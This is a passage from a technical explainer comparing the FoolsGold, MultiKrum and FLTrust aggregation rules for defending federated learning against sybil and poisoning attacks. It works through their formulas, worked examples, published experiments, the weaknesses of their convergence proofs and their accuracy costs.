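$$a_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server clips the result to the range $[0, 1]$. The constant $\kappa$ sets how steep the function is and is unrelated to MultiKrum's robustness coefficient. Fung and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$ throughout, so a rescaled weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.

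Without this step, many sybils could outweigh the honest clients even if each sybil had a tiny weight. If 990 sybils each kept a weight of 0.05, their total weight would be 49.5, while ten honest clients would have a total of at most 10.

Finally, the server applies the weights to the current round's updates:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_i a_i\,\Delta_i$$

Unlike FedAvg, this formula does not depend on how much data a client has, so an attacker gains nothing by duplicating examples. It is also a sum, not an average, so the step gets longer as more clients receive full weight. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes a version that divides the weights by their total, which turns the sum into an average.

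### Two sybils among honest clients

Suppose clients A, B and C are honest and clients D and E are sybils. A and B have a similarity of 0.10, D and E have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.60 to each sybil. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | One minus that | Rescaled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
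| B (honest) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C (honest) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 1 |
| D (sybil) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| E (sybil) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |

The logit function gives the sybils about −2.3, which the server clips to 0. C gets full weight only because of pardoning, which multiplies its similarity of 0.60 by 0.60/0.95. Without pardoning, C's rescaled weight would be 0.44 and its final weight 0.28.

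### Five honest clients who look alike

Now suppose all five clients are honest and have similar data. After pardoning, their highest similarities are 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.98. (The last two are equal because the most similar pair in any group share the same highest value.)

| Client | One minus highest similarity | Rescaled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 |
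| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 |

FoolsGold has excluded two honest clients and halved the weight of a third because of differences of a few hundredths. The cause is the rescaling, which Fung and colleagues added partly to protect groups made up only of honest clients. It protects them when the clients clearly differ. If the highest similarities range from 0 to 0.3, the provisional weights range from 0.7 to 1 and every client gets full weight. But when all the clients are alike, the provisional weights are all close to zero, and dividing them by the largest one magnifies small differences. Leaving out the rescaling would be worse here, since all five clients would get a weight of 0.

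### The original tests

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets. In the standard setup, each class belonged to a single honest client, so there were as many honest clients as classes.

| Data | Examples | Classes | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 10 | One layer |
| Photos of faces (VGGFace2) | 7,380 | 10 | Two deep image networks |
| Network traffic (KDDCup) | 494,020 | 23 | One layer |
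| Product reviews (Amazon) | 1,500 | 50 | One layer |

Most of these tests ran without the update history or the feature weighting, so the main results come from a simpler rule that compares the clients' updates within a single round.

Even so, this rule stopped most of the attacks while keeping accuracy high. In the most extreme test, the attack failed even though 990 sybils with 1s labelled as 7s joined ten honest clients. A larger group of sybils is easier to catch because each sybil has more potential matches. Fung and colleagues also tested five sybils on every pair of digits, and the model misread the targeted digit as the one the attacker intended at most 2% of the time.

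The FoolsGold paper compared FoolsGold with MultiKrum by adding up to nine sybils to ten honest clients. It set MultiKrum's $f$ to the exact number of sybils, which a real server would not know. MultiKrum worked until about a third of the clients were sybils, then failed. Krum's original proof allows for nearly half, but it assumes IID data. In this experiment, the honest clients' updates were far apart and the sybils' updates were close together, so MultiKrum dropped honest clients. FoolsGold still worked against nine sybils and did worst against one.

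*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020), a revised version of the paper, added two more rules to the comparison. One takes the median of each parameter across clients, and the other drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Both failed as the number of sybils grew. Any rule based on the typical update has this problem, because enough sybils can determine which update is typical.

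To find out what each part of the algorithm contributes, Fung and colleagues removed three of them in turn:

- Without the history, five sybils got through on handwritten digits. The sybils trained on one example at a time and mixed in correctly labelled data, so their updates varied a lot from round to round.
- Without pardoning, the attack on the network traffic data still failed, but the model made more errors, particularly on the class under attack. The rule was penalising honest clients.
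- Without the logit function, the 990 sybils succeeded.

With 50 clients, FoolsGold took less than 1.5 seconds per run. But the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the number of clients, as in MultiKrum, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that the server also needs enough memory to hold all the models. They reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over FedAvg on CIFAR-10. In decentralised learning, where there is no server and each participant merges only its neighbours' models, FoolsGold's results depended heavily on who was connected to whom, because a participant connected to only one sybil has no similar model to match it with.

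### Does it survive IID data?

Fung and colleagues claim that FoolsGold also works on IID data, although its premise seems to require non-IID data. They varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to the same mix for every client, and did so separately for ten honest clients and five sybils. The attack succeeded at most about 1% of the time. They attribute this to random batches, which make honest updates differ even when the data are alike, and to the wrong labels, which give the sybils' updates a pattern of their own.

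Those results are attack rates, which don't show whether the rule also silenced honest clients. The example with five similar clients suggests that it could, and so do the results of Awan, Luo and Li (2021), in *CONTRA*, which proposes a competing rule. They argue that on IID data FoolsGold may penalise honest clients and lose a substantial amount of accuracy. When they repeated the test with ten honest clients and five sybils, the results were mixed:

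| Clients' data | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per client | 81.9% | 0.0% |
| Half shared | 89.1% | 1.7% |
| Fully shared (IID) | 87.8% | 6.7% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 1$ | 74.2% | 1.8% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 1000$ | 79.5% | 3.1% |

On fully shared data, the attack succeeded more often than in the original test, but accuracy was higher than with one digit per client. Accuracy drops only with the Dirichlet splits. At $\alpha = 1000$ the clients' class mixes are almost identical, so the results should be similar to those on fully shared data, but accuracy is eight points lower. Some other difference between the two setups probably explains this gap, since similarity between the clients can't.

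Awan and colleagues also ran a larger test with 100 clients, ten of them per round. With 5% attackers and nearly IID digits, accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 90% for plain averaging without an attack. The attack explains very little of this loss, since it succeeded on only 2.1% of the images of one digit. A plausible cause of the rest is that FoolsGold gave some honest clients little or no weight, but confirming this would require a run of FoolsGold without attackers. On the most skewed data, accuracy was even lower, at 73.4%, so non-IID data don't guarantee good results either.

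The later results mostly support the claim that FoolsGold limits this attack on IID data, but give much less support to the claim that it does not penalize honest clients.

### Lone attackers and other limits

FoolsGold cannot recognise a lone attacker, as Fung and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no second sybil with similar updates. It may even favour such an attacker. Suppose four honest clients have similarities of 0.95 to one another and an attacker has a similarity of 0.40 to each of them. After pardoning, the attacker's provisional weight is 0.83 and the honest clients' weights are 0.05. Rescaling and the logit function turn these into 1 and 0, so the server uses only the attacker's update.

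Something like this may have happened in *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), a study of attacks on networks that classify graphs. The study reports that FoolsGold failed to stop a lone malicious client and that the model also got worse at its original task. The proposed explanation, which is only a hypothesis, is that the malicious client received more weight than the honest ones.

Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with MultiKrum. They tested the combination on handwritten digits, with MultiKrum's $f$ set to 1, against five sybils and a separate lone attacker. Each rule alone missed one of the attacks, but the combination stopped both. The lone attacker sent an update aimed directly at the poisoned model in every round, which is the kind of outlier MultiKrum is good at finding. A lone attacker whose updates stayed within the spread of honest updates could escape both rules.

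FoolsGold's theoretical guarantee is weak because it assumes the method's own premise, that sybils resemble each other more than honest clients do. Fung and colleagues prove that training converges as if only honest clients took part, provided that sybils' weights go to 0 and honest clients' weights go to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, this roughly requires similarities above 0.62 between sybils and below 0.38 between honest clients. The proof gives no reason to expect real clients to meet these conditions.

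FoolsGold also has no worst-case bound like MultiKrum's. It uses only an update's direction to set its weight, then adds the update at its full length. A lone attacker who sends an enormous update in a direction nobody else uses gets a weight of 1 and can move the model arbitrarily far. FoolsGold's robustness coefficient is therefore infinite, the same as for plain averaging. Fung and colleagues leave oversized updates to defences that check length or distance.

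Fung and colleagues, who designed FoolsGold, showed in 2020 that groups of sybils can also evade it if they know how the algorithm works and coordinate their updates, although they may need many more accounts than they would against FedAvg. FoolsGold is also designed for targeted attacks. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) found that under untargeted attacks, FoolsGold's accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 77% once nearly half the clients were malicious, while plain averaging kept 81%.

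FoolsGold also needs to see the clients' individual updates so that it can compare them. It therefore can't work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that some federated systems use to protect privacy by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

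## How does FLTrust use the server's own data to weigh clients?

In FLTrust, the server holds a small clean dataset, called the root dataset. It trains on this data in every round and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way as its own. MultiKrum and FoolsGold can only compare clients with one another. Cao and colleagues argue that such methods remain open to carefully crafted updates because they have no root of trust. Any client could be malicious, so the server has nothing reliable to check the updates against. In their tests, with a fifth of the clients malicious, an attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 91%.

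Methods before FLTrust also kept clean data on the server. *H+* (2025) lists several, including Zeno, which uses the server's data to score updates and filters out those with low scores. Filtering requires a threshold for deciding which clients count as malicious. FLTrust mostly avoids needing a threshold by giving each client a continuous weight based on how well its update agrees with the server's.

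The root dataset can be small. Cao and colleagues use 100 examples by default, which a company's staff could collect and label by hand. Google, for example, had employees type on its Android keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction.

### A round of FLTrust

The server sends out the current model $w$. While the clients train, the server trains its own copy on the root dataset, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. This produces a server update $\Delta_0$, which the server compares with the client updates $\Delta_i$.

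Each client then gets a trust score, the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values replaced by 0:

$$\text{TS}_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big)$$

The server also rescales every client update to the length of its own:

$$\bar{\Delta}_i = \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust, and applies the result with a learning rate $\eta$:

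$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\frac{\sum_i \text{TS}_i\,\bar{\Delta}_i}{\sum_i \text{TS}_i}$$

The server's own update is used to set the clients' weights and the length their updates are scaled to, but it is not part of the average. As with FoolsGold, the amount of data a client has doesn't affect its weight. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers, and it makes one comparison per client instead of one per pair of clients.

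If every trust score is 0, the last formula divides by zero. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which tests FLTrust on a classifier of hand-drawn sketches, handles this case by applying the server's own update.

### An honest, an opposed and an oversized update

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and three clients send the updates below.

| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
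|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 62% |
| B (opposed) | (−3, −4) | −1.00 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
| C (oversized) | (50, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) | 38% |

FLTrust's average is (0.96 × (4, 3) + 0.60 × (5, 0)) / 1.56, or about (4.38, 1.85). Plain averaging would have given (17, −0.33), which is far too long and slightly wrong in the second coordinate. B has no influence, but C keeps more than a third of the weight. FLTrust shortens C's update without changing its direction.

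Without the rescaling, the average would be (21.7, 1.85), because C would enter at its full length. Without the cut at zero, B's score of −1 would reverse its update, making it point in the server's direction. But the scores would add up to only 0.56, and dividing by that would stretch the result to (17.6, 12.3), more than four times the length of the server's update. With a second client like B, the scores would add up to −0.44 and the step would point backwards, to about (−29, −25).

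### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust's parts separately on MNIST-0.5, a non-IID split of the MNIST handwritten digits. They divided 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, into ten groups, one per digit. Each training image had a 50% chance of going to its own digit's group. The table shows error rates, and guessing among ten digits would give an error of 0.90. The scaling attack plants a backdoor and multiplies the malicious updates by a large number. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows every update, including the server's, and optimises the malicious updates against FLTrust.

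| Version | No attack | Wrong labels | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| No cut at zero | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Rescaling only the longer updates | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Server's update added with trust 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Server's data alone | 0.21 | – | – | – |

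The cut at zero matters even without an attack. On non-IID data, some honest updates point away from the server's, and the small or negative sums in the example are a likely reason why the error then rises to 0.28. Of these attacks, rescaling matters only for the one that relies on oversized updates.

FLTrust also lengthens short updates, on the theory that they more often come from honest clients. The evidence for this is weak, since leaving short updates unchanged raises the error by at most 0.01.

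Adding the server's update to the average increases the error. Cao and colleagues say this happens because the root dataset is small and the update based on it takes weight away from honest clients. This fits the rise from 0.05 to 0.07 without an attack, but hardly explains an error of 0.94 under the adaptive attack. Training on the root dataset alone gives an error of 0.21, so the clients contribute a great deal even though a fifth of them are malicious.

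The exact shape of the trust score matters less than it may appear from the table. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, point out that nobody has shown the cut at zero to be the best choice. They wanted a version of FLTrust in which the server never sees individual updates. Because a cut at zero is hard to compute on encrypted shares, they replaced it with a cubic polynomial whose scores run from about −0.08 for an opposed update to 1.23 for a perfectly aligned one. They also rescale the final average to the length of the server's update and reverse it if it points away from that update, which solves the division problem. Their version did better than FLTrust under some attacks and worse under others.

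### Trust scores in practice

In the sketch experiments of *Federated Art Chase*, all ten clients had positive trust scores in every round of every run, so the cut at zero never excluded any of them. The honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and the malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29, so FLTrust gave the attackers less weight. The malicious updates scored above zero because they were computed from mostly clean data.

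This was still enough to weaken a backdoor. With three malicious clients out of ten, their share of the weight fell from 34.3% under FedAvg to 18.2% under FLTrust, and the share of marked sketches that the model misread as the attacker intended fell from 21.9% to 1.8%. The attack's success fell proportionally more than its weight, which suggests that the rescaling helped too. With half the clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 4.0% of the marked sketches, and that share was still rising when training ended. With all ten malicious, it worked on 50.2%, because FLTrust had only poisoned updates to weigh.

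Honest clients score only about 0.4 because, in a model with many parameters, the random noise in two updates is nearly at right angles. *H+* describes this as a weakness of cosine similarity, which tends to zero as the number of parameters grows. FLTrust divides the scores by their sum, so low scores do no harm unless they get so low that honest and malicious clients become hard to tell apart.

The evidence on backdoors is contradictory. Cao and colleagues report that the scaling attack's backdoor worked at most 3% of the time against FLTrust on six datasets. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) built on the original code in *FoggyTrust* and found rates below 1%. But in experiments by Xia and colleagues, the same kind of attack worked 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They used different code, 40 clients instead of 100 and a slightly larger share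 of attackers. It is unclear which difference matters.

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested FLTrust on network intrusion detection. They kept the root dataset separate from the clients' data and repeated every run with six random seeds. Two of the ten clients were malicious, reversing their updates and planting a backdoor. On one dataset, FLTrust raised accuracy from 74% under FedAvg to 91%, but the backdoor still worked 93% of the time, compared with 95% without a defence. On another, FLTrust cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 58.6%. FLTrust therefore seems much more dependable against updates that oppose the server's direction than against updates that mostly agree with it and add something harmful.

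### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible one, for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that:

- the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\mu$ and so has a single minimum, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$;
- the gradients' random errors are rarely very large;
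- the data are IID across the clients and the root dataset;
- each client takes a single local step per round.

Neural networks violate the first assumption, and federated data usually violate the third. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) criticise the theory for assuming homogeneous data even though the method is meant for federated learning.

Let $w^*$ be the best model and $w_t$ the shared model after $t$ rounds. Under these assumptions, with high probability,

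$$\|w_t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\eta E_1}{\rho}$$

where

$$1-\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\eta E_2 + 2\eta L$$

The quantities $E_1$ and $E_2$ reflect how far the gradient on the root dataset may be from the true gradient. They shrink roughly with the square root of the number of root examples, so quadrupling the examples roughly halves them, and they grow with the number of parameters. If $1-\rho$ is below 1, the first term of the bound shrinks toward zero as training continues, and only the error due to the root dataset remains.

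The proof rests on a lemma about a single round. Let $v$ be the ideal update, a step straight down the true gradient, and let $\Delta$ be the average that FLTrust computes. Then

$$\|\Delta - v\| \le 3\,\|\Delta_0 - v\| + 2\,\|v\|$$

The first part of the bound becomes small if the root dataset is good, but the second does not. Even if the server's update were perfect, with $\Delta_0 = v$, the lemma would allow any $\Delta$ within $2\|v\|$ of the ideal update. That includes $-v$, a step in exactly the wrong direction, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that a round makes progress.

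FLTrust itself behaves better than this. Every update with a positive score is less than 90 degrees from the server's, so their weighted average must be too. The part of the average that lies along the server's update has length

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{TS}_i^2}{\sum_i \text{TS}_i}\,\|\Delta_0\|$$

which is at least the mean of the positive trust scores times the server's length. In the example with three clients it is 82% of the server's length. If the server's gradient were exact and the scores stayed away from zero, small enough steps would therefore lower the loss in every round. The part at right angles to the server's update is another matter, since FLTrust limits only its length.

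Because the lemma is loose, the published proof does not show that FLTrust converges. The proof sets the learning rate to $\eta = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term of $1-\rho$ equal to $\mu/L$. This term and the square root always add up to more than 1, so the condition for convergence can't be met. With $\mu/L = 0.1$, for instance, they add up to about 1.10, so the bound grows by about 10% per round even with an infinitely large root dataset. Another learning rate wouldn't help, because the lemma's $2\eta L$ always exceeds the progress from a gradient step, which is at most about $\eta L/2$.

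The bound also doesn't show any benefit from using the clients' updates. If the server ignored them and applied its own update, the distance from the ideal would be $\|\Delta_0 - v\|$, which is less than the lemma's bound for FLTrust. The theory therefore gives a better guarantee for the server working alone, but in the MNIST-0.5 test, working alone quadrupled its error.

Xia and colleagues use the same expression for $1-\rho$ in their private version. They describe proving meaningful guarantees under weaker assumptions as an unsolved problem. Molodtsov and colleagues prove convergence without assuming homogeneous data, but for a different rule, which weights each client by how much its update lowers the loss on the server's data. Their proof needs only one honest client per round and requires the honest clients' gradients to be similar, though they need not be identical. The remaining error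 depends on how much these gradients differ and on a term roughly inversely proportional to the size of the server's dataset.

### How large and how representative must the root dataset be?

The root dataset's size was the easier requirement to meet. Cao and colleagues varied it from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5. With 100 examples, FLTrust under attack had about the same error as FedAvg without an attack, and more examples helped only slightly.

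The mix of classes in the root data matters more. In the main tests, the root examples were a random sample of the clients' clean data, set aside before training, so they had the right mix. Cao and colleagues also tested skewed mixes by drawing a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class. At a share of 0.8, the other nine classes had about two examples each.

| Share from one class | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
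|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.5, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

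A moderate bias in the server's data does little damage, but too much makes the model collapse. On CIFAR-10 without any attack, the error rises from 0.21 to 0.90 when one class's share of the server's data increases from 0.6 to 0.8. If most of the data comes from one class, the server's update favours that class, and honest clients with other data then get little or no trust.

As the root dataset becomes more biased, FLTrust loses its protection against attacks before it loses ordinary accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with a share of 0.6, the error is only 0.15 without an attack but 0.90 with one. A server could therefore run for a long time with a root dataset too biased to protect it, and its operator would notice nothing wrong until someone attacked. *XFED* (2026) also found that more bias lowered accuracy without an attack and made attacks more damaging on the Purchase dataset.

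A server can build its root dataset from, for example, data the institution already owns or samples that people contribute with explicit consent, according to *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes another rule that relies on a root dataset. Whatever their origin, the data must be clean. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider or a malicious website has poisoned the root dataset.

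### Layered roots of trust

When groups of clients have very different data, one small dataset may not represent them all. Rassou and Gonzalez therefore give each group its own root dataset. An intermediate server runs FLTrust within the group, and a central server merges the groups' results with FedAvg or a similar rule. The central server computes no trust scores, so it doesn't penalise a group for being unlike the others. The design relies on someone knowing which clients belong together.

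Rassou and Gonzalez tested this with 100 clients in ten groups, where half of each client's data came from the group's main class and a fifth of the clients were malicious. Under attacks designed against Krum and the trimmed mean, another robust rule, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 32% with ordinary FLTrust to 48% and 52%. When the attackers instead trained on wrong labels, accuracy fell from 53% to 50%. They suggest that wrong labels produce plausible updates, and that a group of ten leaves less room for error than a pool of a hundred.

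Part of the gain may come from having more trusted data. Each group had 100 root examples, so the layered version used 1,000 in total, while ordinary FLTrust used 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack dropped from 96% to 79%. Their baseline was also weak, because they could not reproduce the original CIFAR-10 results. Without an attack, their FLTrust reached 53% accuracy, compared with the 82% that Cao and colleagues had reported.

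Their last test used photographs from wildlife cameras in three African reserves, with one group of clients per reserve. An attack lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%, but it lowered the layered version's accuracy only from 65% to 60%. Plain FedAvg did better than both, even under attack. Rassou and Gonzalez attribute this to variation within each reserve, such as day and night shots and different camera positions, which makes even a local root dataset an unreliable guide to what an honest update looks like.

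## How much accuracy do the three rules cost?

A robust rule can lose accuracy even when every client is honest, because it discards or shrinks updates that FedAvg would have used in full. This clean loss is FedAvg's accuracy minus the rule's accuracy when there are no attackers. It affects every run, including runs that nobody attacks. The attack loss is the further drop in the rule's accuracy when some clients are malicious.

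Papers that report only accuracy under attack don't separate the accuracy lost to the attack from the accuracy lost to the rule itself. If a rule scores 50%, the attack may have lowered its accuracy by 30 points, or the rule may have scored about 50% even without an attack.

### Krum in the FLTrust paper

Cao and colleagues measured both quantities on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, 20 of which were malicious in the attacked runs. The table shows error rates.

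| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Wrong labels | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Built against Krum | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Built against the trimmed mean | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Krum lowers accuracy by 38 points even without an attack. Wrong labels and the attack on the trimmed mean cause almost no further loss, so Krum withstands them in a narrow sense. The attack built against Krum lowers accuracy by another 36 points, to the level of random guessing among ten classes. FLTrust lowers accuracy by 2 points without an attack, and the attacks lower it by at most 2 more. FedAvg withstands the attack on Krum better than Krum does, probably because that attack wasn't tuned to FedAvg.

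Rassou and Gonzalez found the same order on MNIST in 2026. Under the attack built against Krum, accuracy was 94% for FLTrust, 89% for FedAvg and 10% for Krum. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 87% for FLTrust and 10% for both FedAvg and Krum, so an attack designed for one rule can evidently ruin another rule's accuracy too.

All of these figures are for Krum, and they are weak evidence about MultiKrum. With $f = 20$, MultiKrum can average 80 of the 100 updates. If the clients are similar, the random noise in each step is then only about 12% larger in norm than in plain averaging, so MultiKrum should lose much less accuracy than Krum when there is no attack.

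### All three rules in one setup

*XFED*, a 2026 paper that proposes a new attack, reports results for all three rules under the same conditions. Its CIFAR-10 test used 50 clients with IID data. Without attackers, FedAvg reached 86.5% accuracy. FoolsGold reached 85.2% (1.3 points lower), MultiKrum 81.6% (5.0 points lower) and FLTrust 80.2% (6.3 points lower).

The three rules lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper tested eight setups, most with IID data, and each rule stayed within two points of FedAvg in at least six. In one setup, MultiKrum beat FedAvg by 4.6 points. Discarding honest updates shouldn't improve accuracy that much on IID data, so a gap of a few points in this table may be due to chance.

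Awan and colleagues left open whether FoolsGold loses accuracy on IID data by giving honest clients little or no weight. The results in *XFED* help answer this, since FoolsGold without attackers never lost more than 2.0 points of accuracy there. It may still have given some clients little or no weight, but if all clients have the same kind of data, the remaining ones can stand in for them, and the only effect is a little more noise.

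The order changes when 20% of clients are malicious. Under the most damaging attack tested against each rule on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with FLTrust, 22.4 with MultiKrum and 53.6 with FoolsGold, which had lost the least of the three without an attack. FedAvg's accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing.

FoolsGold's attack loss also varied a great deal with the attack, the dataset and the share of attackers. On CIFAR-10, two of the seven attacks lowered its accuracy by more than 50 points and four lowered it by 10 to 13. On Fashion-MNIST, none lowered it by more than 4.7 points. On MNIST, FoolsGold did badly with very few attackers, better with more, and badly again as their share approached 30%. The early improvement fits FoolsGold's known weakness against lone attackers.

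The comparison slightly favours FLTrust because MultiKrum faced an attack tailored to Krum, while FLTrust faced no attack tailored to it. This hardly affected the ranking on CIFAR-10, because the tailored attack lowered MultiKrum's accuracy by only 12.6 points, less than several general attacks did.

### FLTrust at 11% and at 98%

Two other recent studies seem to disagree completely about FLTrust. *ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated learning methods, found it close to useless on MNIST, where training without attackers reached 99.4% accuracy. The table shows FLTrust's accuracy under attack for two shares of attackers and for Dirichlet concentrations of 0.5 and 0.3, with the data more skewed at 0.3.

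| Attack | 0.5, 20% malicious | 0.5, 40% malicious | 0.3, 20% malicious | 0.3, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed to one fixed wrong class | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 78.68 |
| Labels changed to random wrong classes | 11.35 | 70.09 | 11.35 | 67.29 |
| Random noise | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| Updates kept close to honest ones | 61.57 | 12.99 | 11.35 | 11.35 |

An accuracy of 11.35% suggests that the model answers "1" to every image, because 1,135 of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set are 1s. This apparently happened in 11 of the 16 runs.

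The attackers can't be the whole explanation. Doubling their number doesn't normally raise accuracy, yet in three of the four comparisons with wrong labels, accuracy was far higher with 40% malicious clients than with 20%.

A more likely cause is the root dataset. Ashraf and colleagues gave the server SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers, while the clients trained on MNIST's scanned handwritten digits. The server's update points towards a model for recognising house numbers, so it is a poor standard for judging updates trained on handwriting. If the shared model keeps misclassifying house numbers, the server's update also stays long, and FLTrust stretches the clients' updates to the same length even when they should be shrinking. Cao and colleagues had already shown that a root dataset with the wrong mix of classes can ruin the model's accuracy without any attacker, and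 here the images themselves differ.

Two results in the same benchmark complicate this explanation. Sageflow, another rule that uses trusted data on the server, had the same house-number photos and still reached about 99% on MNIST under the attacks with wrong labels. It uses the photos to check how each client's model performs, so it doesn't depend on the direction of an update. The second result is harder to explain, because FLTrust itself scored 93% to 98% on MNIST in the benchmark's backdoor tests. Poor root data may therefore make FLTrust fragile without always making it fail.

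By contrast, *Federated Art Chase*, the October 2026 study of hand-drawn sketches, found almost no difference in accuracy between FLTrust and FedAvg. Without attackers, FLTrust reached 97.66% and 97.62% in two runs, and FedAvg reached 97.62% and 97.64%. The test set had 5,000 images, so the largest gap is two images. FLTrust excluded no clients in these runs, so it lost no client's data.

This setup was easy for FLTrust. The root dataset had 1,000 sketches, 100 per class, from the same collection as the clients' data. The model had already learned the task before federated training began, and the clients changed only its last layer, about 1.3% of the parameters.

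Federated training also added no accuracy for FLTrust to lose. The model scored 97.66% before it and 97.64% after 50 rounds of FedAvg, so a server that ignored every client would have done just as well. About 80% of the test images had also been in the starting model's training data. The study shows that FLTrust doesn't reduce the accuracy of an already trained model, but not how much accuracy FLTrust loses when most of it has to come from the clients' training.

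The two studies don't really conflict, because one gave FLTrust unsuitable root data, while the other gave it suitable data and a model that needed no further improvement. Less extreme setups give better estimates of FLTrust's accuracy loss without an attack. On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues measured a loss of 2 points, and *XFED* reported 6.

The other figures in ATR-Bench also need caution. With random wrong labels on MNIST, MultiKrum's accuracy was 10% with 20% malicious clients and 92% with 40%, again the reverse of what one would expect. FoolsGold scored 90% to 98% on MNIST against wrong labels. Against malicious updates kept close to honest ones, with 40% malicious clients, it scored 17% at a concentration of 0.5 and 97% at 0.3. But in the column with the 97% figure, five of the eight rules have the same accuracy, to two decimals, as under the fixed wrong labels, which looks like a copying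 error.

The CIFAR-10 figures are more believable. At a concentration of 0.5, when 20% of clients used fixed wrong labels, FoolsGold scored 60.1% and MultiKrum 50.2%. Training without attackers or a robust rule reached 67.2%. Ashraf and colleagues report no attack-free runs for the robust rules, so we can't tell how much of MultiKrum's 17-point deficit would remain without an attack.

### Why filtering costs more on non-IID data

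If data are IID, it hardly matters which honest clients a rule drops, and the dropped clients vary randomly from round to round. On non-IID data, a rule tends to drop the same unusual clients repeatedly, so information found only in their data never reaches the model.

Suppose ten clients are all honest and three of them hold examples of a rare class. For a parameter that helps to recognise this class, those three send +1 and the other seven send 0, so the mean is 0.3. The server runs MultiKrum with $f = 2$, so each client's score covers its six nearest neighbours. The seven clients that send 0 each have six identical neighbours, so they score 0. The three that send +1 each have only two identical neighbours and four more at distance 1, so they score 4.

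With $m = 8$, MultiKrum averages the seven zeros and one +1, which gives 0.125, less than half the honest mean. With $m = 6$, it averages six zeros, so the model learns nothing about the rare class in this round. The same will probably happen in the next round.

FoolsGold makes the opposite error. It can reduce the weight of clients whose data resembles other clients' data, while a client with data unlike anyone else's keeps its full weight.

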